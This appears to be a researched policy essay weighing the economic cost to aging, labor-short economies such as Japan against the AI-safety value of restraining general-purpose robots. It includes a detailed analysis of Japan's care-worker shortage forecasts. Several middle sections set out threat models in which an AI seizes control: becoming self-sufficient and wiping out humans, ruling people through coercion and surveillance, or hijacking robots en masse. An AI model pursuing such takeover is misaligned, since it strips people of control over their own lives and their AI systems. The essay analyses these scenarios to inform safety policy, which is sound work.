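# What aging, labor-short economies would give up by restraining general-purpose robots

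## What would restraint on general-purpose robots mean, and for which economies?

A general-purpose robot is a mobile machine that can handle objects and do many physical tasks, which its owner sets by changing its software or instructions. Chinese companies make most of those now on sale, usually in a roughly human shape. Governments in countries with shrinking workforces hope to use them in nursing homes, on building sites, on farms and in factories.

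Some people who worry about AI takeover, a future in which AI systems seize control from humans, would prefer general-purpose robots to arrive slowly. Their reason is that AI systems need human labor to build, power and repair the equipment they run on, across the AI supply chain of mines, chip factories, equipment makers, power plants and data centers. General-purpose robots could one day do that labor and help bring about what the researcher Ajeya Cotra, interviewed in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, calls self-sufficient AI. Such AI could keep itself running without people.

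From here on, restraint means any deliberate policy that delays, caps or conditions the development or use of general-purpose robots for the sake of AI safety. A rule that keeps robots out of schools to protect teachers may look the same to a robot maker, but it doesn't count as restraint because it has a different purpose.

### What a forgone robot costs

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative it rules out. Suppose a couple keep a spare bedroom empty for visiting grandchildren when a lodger would pay $600 a month for it. The empty room costs them $600 a month in lost rent, though they may well decide that having space for the grandchildren is worth it. If the only lodger in town would pay $300, the room costs them $300 a month, even if they had hoped to charge more.

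Restraint likewise causes losses that nobody is billed for, such as uncovered shifts and unbuilt houses. The size of the loss depends on what the robots would have done and what people would do without them. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, makes this point about spending on AI, arguing that it should be compared with realistic alternatives on full social return, not just private profit. If a nursing home without a robot would buy a hoist and raise wages, the loss from restraint is the difference in value between the two arrangements, not the whole value of the care.

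A convenient unit for such losses is the worker-equivalent, the amount of robot work that replaces one full-time worker. A robot that reliably does half of a hospital porter's job counts as 0.5.

### Specialized machines and general ones

Nearly all the robots now at work are specialized for one task or a narrow set of tasks, such as welding, milking cows or lifting patients. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that in 2025 the world made about 570,000 robotic arms, 33 million wheeled robots (most of them vacuum cleaners) and about 16,000 humanoids. So a policy aimed only at general-purpose robots would leave almost the whole existing industry alone.

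Humanoid counts are only a proxy for the number of general-purpose robots, but no better count is available. "Humanoid" describes a robot's shape rather than its abilities, so a wheeled base with two good arms could be general-purpose, while a two-legged machine that can only dance would not be.

The two kinds used to be easy to tell apart because an engineer had to program each arm for each job. Software trained on many tasks is making the distinction less clear. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) describe robotics foundation models, which learn from several kinds of data, including text and images, before they are given a particular job. With a good enough model, an arm that packs boxes could switch to sorting laundry when someone types a new instruction. Better software can also make up for crude hardware.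 Denain and Rivière cite the company Physical Intelligence, which got high-precision work out of simple grippers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* goes further, arguing that an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some remote work already requires real-time control and spatial reasoning.

If that is right, some machines will become general-purpose years after their sale, through a software update. A rule about hardware (legs, hands, onboard computing power) is fairly easy to check at the factory, but it restricts harmless machines along with worrying ones. A rule about software targets the danger more directly but is much harder to enforce. Remotely operated robots are harder still to regulate, because their bodies may be as capable as any humanoid's even though a person elsewhere directs some or all of their movements, and the owner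 could later install software that replaces that person.

### The forms restraint could take

No country appears to have a law, or even a detailed bill, that limits general-purpose robots to guard against AI takeover. Existing proposals vary greatly in how detailed they are.

The fullest form of restraint is a cap on the number of robots. *AI 2040*, a long scenario from the AI Futures Project also known as Plan A, describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI down, as a recommendation and not a prediction. Its main aim, Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, is to delay superintelligence until 2040. As part of the deal, the participating countries would let their production of robots and computing power grow no more than fourfold a year, and companies would need a permit for each robot. In the scenario, the American cap is 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit costs about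 $200,000.

This cap is much looser than the word suggests. Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months, which is how fast Denain and Rivière find humanoid production grew between 2022 and 2025. 80 million robots in one country is eight times the 10 million that Japan hopes to have by 2040, according to Ticong (2026) in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*. An aging economy would feel the cap through the permit price. Spread over a robot's working life of five years, $200,000 comes to $40,000 a year, not counting the cost of the robot. Many care workers (paid workers who help frail or disabled people eat, wash and move about, and who are not licensed nurses) earn less than that. The fee might be trivial in the scenario's economy, where American output grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, but in an economy like today's it would keep robots out of most nursing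 homes and leave them to industries that could pay.

Under Plan A, the countries would also confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties could monitor. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that this would keep any country from secretly outgrowing the rest. A chip factory can move into a zone, but a nursing home can't move without its residents, so the effect on aging economies would depend heavily on whether the rule covered services.

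Bans on combinations of capabilities are at an earlier stage, with only the outline of a policy so far. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that some civilian robots with high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing for a very capable AI might need bans or close regulation in sensitive settings, but they concede that few, if any, of these limits would have no economic cost. Readers commenting on Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, have proposed blunter rules. One would ban humanoids and other dexterous robots outright. Another would allow repair robots if operators controlled them on site rather than over the internet, with at most ten robots each. The first reader made the good objection that inspectors can see whether a robot has human-level dexterity but cannot easily see whether it has a wireless connection. That reader also admitted that a ban would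 have a "huge economic cost" but did not estimate it.

The simplest form of restraint is a delay, though nobody seems to have written a proposal for one that covers only robots. It could last until a set date, with no sales before 2035, for example, or until developers pass some test of whether they can control their AI systems. Delaying only the use of robots would cost much less than delaying their development. If companies may keep building factories and training software during the delay, robots can spread quickly once it ends, whereas a halt to development pushes back every later step.

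Governments are already restricting these machines for other reasons. Post Journal's *Bans on robot teachers introduced* (2026) reports that three New York state senators want to stop schools from using robot teachers, after one district proposed putting a humanoid in its science and arts classes. In the U.S. Congress, the *Humanoid Robotics Oversight and Blocking of Obtainment from Totalitarians Act of 2025* was introduced on national security grounds. Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives later passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots. Days after that report, the government went much further, as described in Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). The U.S. government has therefore shut useful robots out of its market, though its concern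 was foreign suppliers and it presumably hopes that American firms will fill the gap. Restraint for safety's sake would have to apply to American firms too.

### Which economies have most at stake

Economies with many old people, a shrinking workforce and few foreign workers have the most to lose from restraint. The figures below are approximate values for around 2025, with working age defined as 15 to 64.

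| | Share of people over 65 | Change in working-age population, 2025 to 2040 | Foreign share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29% | −15% | 4% |
| South Korea | 20% | −19% | 4% |
| Germany | 23% | −5% to −10%, depending on migration | 16% |
| China | 16% | −12% | well under 1% |

Japan is the oldest of the four, but Korea's workforce is set to shrink faster. Germany is older than Korea but less exposed to restraint, because it already fills many jobs with people from other countries and could recruit more. It can often realistically hire an immigrant instead of using a robot. China is still the youngest, but it takes in almost no foreign workers and makes most of the world's humanoids, so restraint would hurt it as both a user and a seller.

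Gioino (2026) reports that Japan's population fell in 2024 for the fourteenth year in a row and that its working-age population will shrink by nearly 15 million over the next two decades. Gioino also cites a 2024 survey in which Japanese firms named labor shortages as their main reason for turning to automation and AI. Japan's legal cap on yearly overtime has worsened the shortage of truck drivers and construction workers, to whom it has applied since April 2024.

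Population figures do not measure labor shortages, though. A labor shortage exists when employers cannot fill jobs at the wages they offer, whether or not higher wages would fill them. A country can lose a tenth of its workers and have no shortage if pay rises enough or if demand for what those workers produced falls. The table shows where hiring is likely to get harder, but not how many robots each economy needs.

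### What the robots can do now

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 worldwide from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. Figures from AgiBot, the largest maker, are consistent with Counterpoint's estimate but give it only limited support, because they rely partly on Counterpoint's own data. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in those six months, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), and uses Counterpoint's data to put its market share at 43.1%, which implies a total of about 22,500.

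Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count of humanoid robots for the year had passed 38,000 by the end of September. With the roughly 16,000 from 2025, the world has made about 54,000 humanoids in 21 months. Under the projection Gioino cites, Japan's working-age population will shrink by more than that number in an average month.

Many of the 54,000 are not doing a job that a person would otherwise do. Denain and Rivière judged in April 2026 that most humanoids could do little useful work and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to machines that serve the public in places such as parks and shops. By contrast, the *Digital Journal* story says most humanoids work in confined industrial spaces such as car plants and warehouses. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as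 industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) also reports that industry is becoming a bigger customer. The first two accounts deserve more weight because they come from people who counted robots and asked who bought them, while the claim about car plants is a passing line in a news story. Still, the industrial share seems to be growing.

General-purpose robots are further behind in care work. *Japan desperately wants 10 million AI robots by 2040* (Udinmwen, 2026) shows a wheeled humanoid carrying dishes on a tray in a trial at a Nagoya hospital. This is useful, but much easier than lifting a frail person out of bed.

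Restraint would take away very little in 2026, because nearly all the benefits that could be lost depend on software that doesn't yet work well enough and factories that don't yet exist. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world can currently make only about 500,000 humanoids a year because of the limited supply of precision reducers, the gearing that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think output of 1.5 to 3 million a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, though every country that wanted robots would have to share that output.

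### Putting off a benefit and giving it up

Most of the benefits of general-purpose robots are still to come, so the cost of restraint depends heavily on whether it ends. A permanent ban can cost an economy several times as much as a delay, which only postpones the benefits.

If a delay of *D* years makes each year's benefits from robots arrive *D* years later but otherwise leaves them unchanged, and people discount the future at a rate *r* a year, the delay destroys a share of the benefits' present value equal to 1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*D*). At 3% a year, a five-year delay loses about 14% of the value, a ten-year delay 26% and a twenty-year delay 45%. A permanent ban loses all of it. An estimate of what robots would be worth to Japan by 2040 is therefore little use for measuring the loss from restraint without an assumption about how long the restraint will last.

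Delays don't always end on schedule, which complicates the calculation. The *Astral Codex Ten* post warns that international deals tend to fall apart, and cites the short-lived 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. A delay that depends on a treaty may therefore end too early to achieve its purpose. By contrast, a domestic licensing rule could easily remain after the reasons for it are gone, because the firms and workers it protects come to rely on it.

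The formula treats a late benefit as the same benefit at a discount. That is reasonable for a factory, where later output can make up for some of the money lost in 2032, but it is wrong for care, because people keep aging during the delay. For a woman who is 88 in 2032 and needs help getting out of bed, delaying a robot's arrival at her nursing home until 2042 has the same effect as banning it.

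## How much safety comes from AI's need for human labor?

Restraint would prolong AI's physical dependence on human labor, in exchange for losses like hers. AI systems run on chips, which need constant electricity and wear out after some years. People operate the power plants, mine the quartz that becomes silicon and service the machines in the chip factories. The safety argument is that an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power supply and stop running. An AI with any goals for the future would therefore have to keep people alive until machines could take over their work. Until then, people have some leverage because they can refuse to do that work, and they have time to find and fix what is wrong with their AI systems.

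AI Impacts, a research group, made an early version of this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had compared losing a conflict with a powerful AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The group argued that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably be doomed too. Michael Vermeer of RAND later listed in Scientific American four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the goal of doing so, control of physical systems that could do it, the ability to win human helpers and hide its actions, and a way to carry on without people. Restraining general-purpose robots mainly makes the last of these harder to obtain.

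The argument assumes that the AI cares whether it survives, and an AI deployed by a doomsday cult might not. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* concedes that an AI could kill everybody and itself without robots, which it would need only if it wanted the planet afterward.

### What self-sufficiency would take

In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, chips, factories, power plants and robots that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a system would have to repair buildings and power lines constantly just to stay on. To grow, it would also have to mine more quartz, make more chips and build more data centers, and over the long run find substitutes for whatever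 ran out.

Cotra's definition depends on both what AI can do and what people have installed. An AI might be able to run a power plant through robots while humans still ran every plant. If those humans all died, the AI might not build the robots it needed before the grid failed. Restraint would work by widening this gap between ability and deployment. But Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption inside the AI industry by no more than a couple of years.

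A later post in Planned Obsolescence breaks the path to full automation into three thresholds, which apply to any sector of the economy:

- **Adequacy:** with no people at all, the machines can still produce something, however little.
- **Parity:** removing the AI systems would cut output more than removing the people would.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would raise output.

Farming has not reached even the first of these. If nobody could do farm work tomorrow, output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. If the machines vanished but the farmers stayed, Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farmers and machines depend on each other. Farming would reach adequacy when machines could bring in even a poor harvest without people, and supremacy when human help only made the results worse, as it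 now does in chess.

The sector that matters most for AI's physical dependence on humans is the AI supply chain, which Cotra calls AI production. Bare adequacy in this sector would not quite make AI self-sufficient, because a machine economy that replaced its chips more slowly than they wore out would shrink to nothing. But AI would need far less than supremacy. Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first, and the resulting systems to learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need. She thinks automating AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough robots and other machinery for it to operate. If so, machinery would be the last big thing AI lacked, which is the best reason to think that restraining robots could matter.

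### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated how soon AI might become self-sufficient in a 2026 Asterisk piece. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

Lee and Cotra disagree about how much robots' hands limit them. Lee doubts that any current robot comes near the human hand, with its many touch sensors and fine control of force. According to Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one from the robot maker Unitree has 94 sensors. Cotra suspects that poor software holds robots back more than poor bodies do. An example from AI Frontiers supports her view: amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense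 of touch. Lee grants that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have, say, bigger knobs. So hands probably don't explain the forty-year gap between their forecasts.

Durability and repair look like more serious obstacles. A human body can work for decades, whereas Lee's typical example of a prototype that isn't yet a product is a machine that runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days. Six years earlier, he had watched Starship's sidewalk delivery robots and thought they would soon be everywhere. They worked but still haven't spread that widely, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins are part of the reason. An AI fighting for survival could ignore profit, but its robots would have to repair one another faster than they broke. Even a very clever AI might not achieve that quickly, because engineers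 learn how a part wears by wearing it out. Inference Magazine makes this point about touch sensors, arguing that simulation is an imperfect substitute for a month of hard use.

AI might also need workers for their tacit knowledge, the know-how that isn't in textbooks. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and manuals behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this know-how because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error, though it would do the work badly at first.

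Finally, they disagree about how many people AI will continue to need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems, and Lee agrees. Cotra can imagine a future in which millions of robots do this work, with only thousands of people doing the remaining tasks. Lee can't, because those tasks are spread across many places. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work still needs someone in Chile.

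The need to build enough robots would probably hold AI back for years, not decades. At 10 million humanoids a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030, replacing 30 million workers one for one would take three years. Frequent breakdowns would lengthen that, and robots that worked three shifts would shorten it. Lee's figure of fifty years must therefore rest mostly on his doubts about durability and about the last few percent of tasks. He has said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids would change his mind. Their numbers are rising fast, but so many go to laboratories and showrooms that the rise is still only weak evidence against his view.

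Nobody has properly measured how much AI depends on human labor. Cotra would like someone to map the AI supply chain and work out how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Until someone does, both forecasts are educated guesses. If Lee is right, AI will need human labor into the 2070s whatever governments do, and restraint would add almost no safety for decades. Aging economies would also give up less by restraining robots, since robots that break down every week would be little help in a nursing home. If Cotra is right, restraint could make a real difference to safety in the 2030s.

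### Ruling people instead of replacing them

An AI could take power while still depending on people. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human ratings and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, defines takeover without mentioning robots. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him describing AI systems that pursue goals, "call the shots", and can no more be stopped by one person than the U.S. military can. Cotra agrees in Planned Obsolescence that AI might plausibly take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

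Such an AI would also have no need to hurry. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once humans lose control they will probably never regain it, so the AI could turn one part of the population against another at any time. It could also order people to build the robots that would replace them. Any policy of restraining robots would presumably end once an AI took charge.

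The reply is that tens of millions of workers are hard to rule because they can work slowly, break things or walk out. AI Frontiers describes a similar relationship between citizens and states. Governments have needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep them accountable, while rulers with oil wealth can ignore their people and often do. Being needed does give workers some leverage, but many regimes have run on forced labor for generations, and workers under an AI's surveillance might find it even harder to organize. Physical dependence on workers would probably make a takeover harder, though not impossible, to carry out and easier to reverse, and it would give the AI a reason to keep its workers fed.

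How much leverage people keep depends on how many of them the AI needs. Cotra worries in Asterisk that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors would be enough to meet that need. Restraint would therefore do most good if it kept the number in the millions, and a cap on the total number of robots may not do that. Plan A's American cap of 80 million robots is probably higher than the "tens of millions" of people Cotra counts in the AI supply chain worldwide today, though the comparison is rough because the supply chain would have grown by then. A country could stay under such a cap and still staff every chip factory with robots, while leaving its nursing homes with none.

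### Workers with earpieces

AI could also get a great deal of physical work done by telling people what to do. This is the first phase of the process described in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). An industrial explosion is a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought, a research organization, expects it to unfold roughly as follows:

1. AI directs human workers, for example through phones that see and hear what they are doing. Individual workers become about twice as productive, better-run firms triple output, and former office workers roughly double the manual workforce. Forethought rounds the combined gain to about ten times today's physical output.
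2. Robots replace the workers, and the number of robots doubles about once a year.
3. Tiny machines build things at a very small scale, and the stock of them might double in days or weeks.

The estimate of yearly doubling starts with American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories devoted to making more factories would take about two years to double. Forethought thinks round-the-clock operation and better management by AI would cut this to a year or less. It calls its work a rough research note, but AI Frontiers reaches about the same speed by a different method, using government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another.

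The first phase, as Cotra described it to Lee, needs no robots, because people wearing head cameras and earpieces do unskilled work while the AI supplies the expertise. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, although he believes it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. This arrangement would weaken workers' leverage even if they kept their jobs. Today, a technician who knows the quirks of one machine in a Taiwanese chip factory is very hard to replace. With an AI instructing them through an earpiece, almost anyone could do her job, and a strike by a few thousand experts would no longer stop production. Restraining robots might even speed this up, since firms that can't buy them have more reason to get the most out of their workers.

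People who wear earpieces can still take them off, however, and they can do only so much. Forethought's tenfold gain happens once, whereas robot factories can keep doubling. Restraint would keep the world in the first phase and so prevent the part of the explosion that most threatens human control. But the limit on growth in that phase may be high. AI Frontiers calculates that if people had to do only one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers.

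Restraint that only reduces the number of robots would achieve much less. If the number of robots doubles every year, starting with an eighth as many delays reaching any given total by only three years.

### Ways around general-purpose robots

Self-sufficient AI might not need general-purpose robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent AI directing people and machines in laboratory research to produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. According to the forum post on robotic infrastructure, this route would appeal to an AI because it is secret and fast. Ordinary robot factories would be visible, and people could attack them before they were finished.

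Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find some such technology, but he thinks it might take decades. Cotra finds it hard to give the route a very low probability. Nobody has much evidence either way, since no such machine exists. It seems clear that a laboratory needs little manual labor, so a limit on humanoids would hardly slow it down. Controls on the companies that make DNA to order would be more useful.

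Specialized robots are a more ordinary way around restraint, which wouldn't apply to them. Lee expects arms fixed to factory floors and self-driving vehicles to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs, leaving a person to carry parts, unload the truck and fix the robot. Cotra agrees that specialized machines could greatly reduce the number of people AI needs, though eliminating the need entirely might take humanoids or something more exotic. In that case, restraint would preserve human labor in only the last few percent of tasks. A power plant that needs a human mechanic once a month still isn't self-sufficient, but that mechanic is much easier to bribe, threaten or replace than a full staff.

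### If takeover comes within three years

All of this assumes that AI won't be dangerous until the robots arrive. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years and meaningful risk within six to twelve months. According to Wells, he thinks the three-year risk is about 50% if AI development continues at full speed. Constantin (2026) reports his estimate for the coming year in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

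Christiano's three years, counted from that lecture, end in November 2029. Even if demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière expect the industry to spend much of 2028 building factories. There would probably be a few million humanoids at most by November 2029, far fewer than the tens of millions of people who now keep AI running. An AI that took over by then would have to rule through people, so restraining robots would have removed some that the AI didn't need. Constantin quotes Christiano calling on AI laboratories to stop their work on algorithms "right now", a remedy that doesn't involve robots.

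Christiano also told his audience that much of the risk comes later, though this is one expert's judgment about something that has never happened. If the dangerous period turns out to be the 2030s, governments may need to have rules in place before millions of robots are at work. And an AI that seized power in 2029 would still be vulnerable. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that it would be trying to become more self-sufficient, and that people could watch for signs of this. A sudden rush to build robots would be easier to spot in a world that had few of them.

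Still, the timing objection is the hardest of the four to answer. Anyone who shares Christiano's view of the next three years should put nearly all their effort into slowing or controlling AI itself, because restraining robots would come too late to help much.

### Fewer machines to seize

Restraint has a second safety benefit, which is that it leaves fewer robots for someone else to take over. This benefit holds whether or not AI can survive without people. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update or hack could put millions of robots under the control of a hostile government, a criminal group or a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of its makers. General-purpose robots are more dangerous than specialized ones because an attacker can do more with them. For example, a hijacked robot vacuum can trip people up, but a hijacked humanoid can turn on the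 gas.

The number of robots matters here from the start, even if there are too few to make an AI self-sufficient. Their location also matters. A robot in a nursing home adds very little to an AI's ability to run a chip factory unless somebody ships it there, but it is within reach of people who can't run away. The robots are also likely to share weaknesses, so a single flaw in AgiBot's software could leave a large part of the world's stock of humanoids vulnerable.

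However, restraint would reduce this danger less than the most alarming scenarios suggest. Vermeer and colleagues imagine an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in an area where about a million people live or work. Drones and vehicles carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks while driverless cars and locomotives block the roads and railways. Hardly any of these machines are general-purpose robots, so restraint would leave almost all of them on sale. Restraint would also do little against the threat in *Infinite Potential*, in which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on an exercise they ran four times with participants playing senior American officials. The participants responded to a huge cyberattack, then learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were behind it. The agents had spread through the world's computer networks and could control power and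 water supplies as well as robots and drones. Many participants asked for backup systems for critical infrastructure, which would help whether or not the attacker had robots.

Some ways of making robots hard to hijack would give up less than restraint would. Vermeer and colleagues suggest several, such as allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorized charging station. Such rules would let a hospital keep its robots. But Vermeer and colleagues also point out that if robots had been doing the repairs for years, trained people might be scarce after an attack. The rules would do little about that, while restraint would keep more of those people in practice.

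### Which catastrophes would become less likely

Restraining general-purpose robots is most directly relevant to the risk that an AI causes human extinction and intends to survive it. Such an AI would have to replace the people who keep it running, and general-purpose robots are the most obvious replacement. Restraint would also reduce the harm from a mass hijacking of robots, roughly in proportion to the number it kept out of use. Its effect on a takeover that left people alive and working would be smaller and harder to predict, because it would depend on the difficulty of governing millions of people who might refuse to work.

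It would do almost nothing about an engineered pandemic released by an AI indifferent to its own survival, or about a cyberattack on the power grid. It also wouldn't prevent the slow loss of control described in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), where the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux worries that people will hand over one decision after another for convenience, with no dramatic moment when they notice what they have lost. People make those decisions on computers, so a country with no humanoid robots could still hand over all of them.

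Even for extinction, restraint improves safety only if it covers the AI supply chain in nearly every country that could host one. AI Frontiers argues that this is very hard, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the first country to allow the robots would become vastly richer within a few years. If Japan and Germany kept robots out of nursing homes while another country put them in mines and chip factories, Japan and Germany would bear most of the burden, and AI would become self-sufficient about as soon as it would have without their restraint.

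The gain also depends on how people use the extra years, because needing human labor doesn't improve an AI's goals. A ten-year delay could be very valuable if researchers used it to learn how to control AI systems. If they made no progress, people would face the same danger when the delay ended, probably with more capable AI.

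## How many care workers will aging societies lack?

How much aging societies would lose by restraining care robots depends partly on how many care workers they will lack in the years when robots might have helped. The most frequently quoted figure comes from Japan. In *Japan Healthcare Caregiving Technologies*, the U.S. government's International Trade Administration tells American exporters to expect "a projected shortage of 570,000 workers" there by 2040. This official figure is not a forecast of unfilled jobs.

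### Where the 570,000 comes from

Japan has had public insurance for long-term care since 2000. Municipalities run it and assess how much help each applicant needs. Every three years they also forecast how many people will use each service, mainly from the number of residents in each age group and how often people of that age need care. The prefecture multiplies the expected number of users by the current number of care workers per user to estimate how many workers it will need. To forecast how many it will have, it estimates how many workers will quit, how many of those will take another care job and how many newcomers will join. The shortage is the number of workers needed minus the number expected.

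Yamaguchi prefecture, for example, had 28,124 care workers in 2022. It expects to need 31,750 in 2040 but to have 28,934, which would leave it 2,816 short.

Japan's national figure does not account for expected changes in the care workforce. The health ministry's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, released in 2024, adds up the prefectures' projected needs for 2040, which total 2.72 million workers, and subtracts the 2.15 million people who worked in care in 2022. The difference, about 570,000, is the growth required, and it equals the shortage only if the workforce stays the same size. The same method gives 3,626 for Yamaguchi prefecture, which is too high because the prefecture expects to gain a few workers. It gives only 4,500 for Kagawa prefecture, which expects its workforce to shrink from 18,359 to 16,165 and would lack about 6,700 workers in 2040.

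The correct starting point for the subtraction is the 2022 workforce of 2.15 million. The English version of the Digital Agency's *Field Productivity Dashboard* mistakenly lists that workforce as about 2.4 million, which would leave a difference of only 320,000. In the ministry's release, 2.4 million is the number of workers needed in 2026.

570,000 may still be a fair estimate of the shortage, because the workforce forecasts that the health ministry collected from all 47 prefectures in 2021 happen to add up to about 2.15 million for 2040, the same as the 2022 headcount. But those forecasts already look too high.

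The figure counts people, many of whom work part-time, so full-time equivalents are easier to compare with robots. In the same 2024 release, full-time equivalents rise from 1.63 million to 2.06 million, so Japan would need the equivalent of about 430,000 more full-time care workers in 2040. If a robot could do half of a full-time care worker's job, 860,000 robots would cover that, less than a tenth of the 10 million that Japan hopes to have by then.

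### How earlier forecasts turned out

Japan has forecast its 2025 care workforce several times. The table shows three of these forecasts. The expected workforce for 2021 is the sum of the prefectures' figures.

| Year of forecast | Workers needed in 2025 | Workforce expected in 2025 | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.53 million | 2.15 million | 377,000 |
| 2018 | 2.45 million | 2.11 million | 337,000 |
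| 2021 | 2.43 million | 2.21 million | about 220,000 |

These forecasts exclude the effects of policies adopted after they were made. The ministry published *2025年に向けた介護人材にかかる需給推計（確定値）について* (2015) to show prefectures how large a gap they had to close, so a forecast proved wrong by better recruitment would have served its purpose.

Recruitment did not improve enough. According to a ministry handbook, the care workforce grew every year from the start of the insurance until 2022, then fell by 29,000 in 2023, to 2.126 million. That is about 320,000 below the 2.45 million that the ministry said in 2018 would be needed by 2025. The 2018 forecast therefore looks almost perfect, though much of the match may be luck. The ministry later changed how it estimates the workforce, and it warns in *第８期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について* that the 2018 forecasts can't be compared with later ones.

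The 2021 forecast is a cleaner test. It projected 2.18 million care workers in 2023 if nothing changed, and a need for 2.33 million. The actual workforce was about 54,000 smaller than projected and about 200,000 short of the need, even though the government had since raised care workers' pay and recruited abroad. At least one prefecture, Toyama, has kept losing care workers. It had 236 fewer in 2024 than in 2023, its third fall in a row.

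Forecasters have also overestimated how many people would need care. The Japan Times (2018) reported prefectural forecasts totaling 7.7 million people by fiscal 2025, up from 6.29 million. The actual number in December 2025 was 7.36 million, according to the ministry's *介護保険事業状況報告の概要（令和７年１２月暫定版）*, so the increase was about a quarter smaller than forecast. The projected need for care workers in 2040 also fell, from 2.80 million in the 2021 forecast to 2.72 million in the 2024 one.

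Some of this may be good news, such as old people staying healthier. But a shortage can also lower the forecasts of need, because they start from how many people use each service. When the last home-help agency in a town closes, its customers stop being users, so the next forecast might show less need for home helpers there.

The timing of the shortage matters more to the effect of restraint than an error of a few percent in the total. The ministry wanted 250,000 of the 570,000 extra workers by 2026, four years into an eighteen-year period. No robot could do a care worker's job in those years under any policy, so restraint can't have caused that part of the shortage. It could affect the remaining 320,000 jobs, and any of the first 250,000 still unfilled when capable robots become available.

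### How much one assumption can change

The services a government plans to offer can affect the need for care workers as much as the number of people who grow old. According to the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, a government council estimated in 2008 that Japan would need 2.12 million care workers in 2025 if services stayed as they were, and between 2.50 and 2.55 million if the government carried out the reforms it was considering. The reforms raised the estimate by about 400,000 workers, more than the whole shortage in any of the later forecasts.

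The choice of unit can turn a surplus into a shortage. Yokkaichi, an industrial city in central Japan, expects to have 78 more care workers than it needs in 2035 by headcount, but 122 too few in full-time equivalents (*介護人材需給推計ワークシート まとめ*). The national total also obscures local differences. The health ministry's *「2040年に向けたサービス提供体制等のあり方」検討会について* (2025) describes thinly populated areas where demand for care is already falling, and cities where it will still be rising after 2040. Care workers in the thinly populated areas usually can't commute to those cities, but robots could be moved there.

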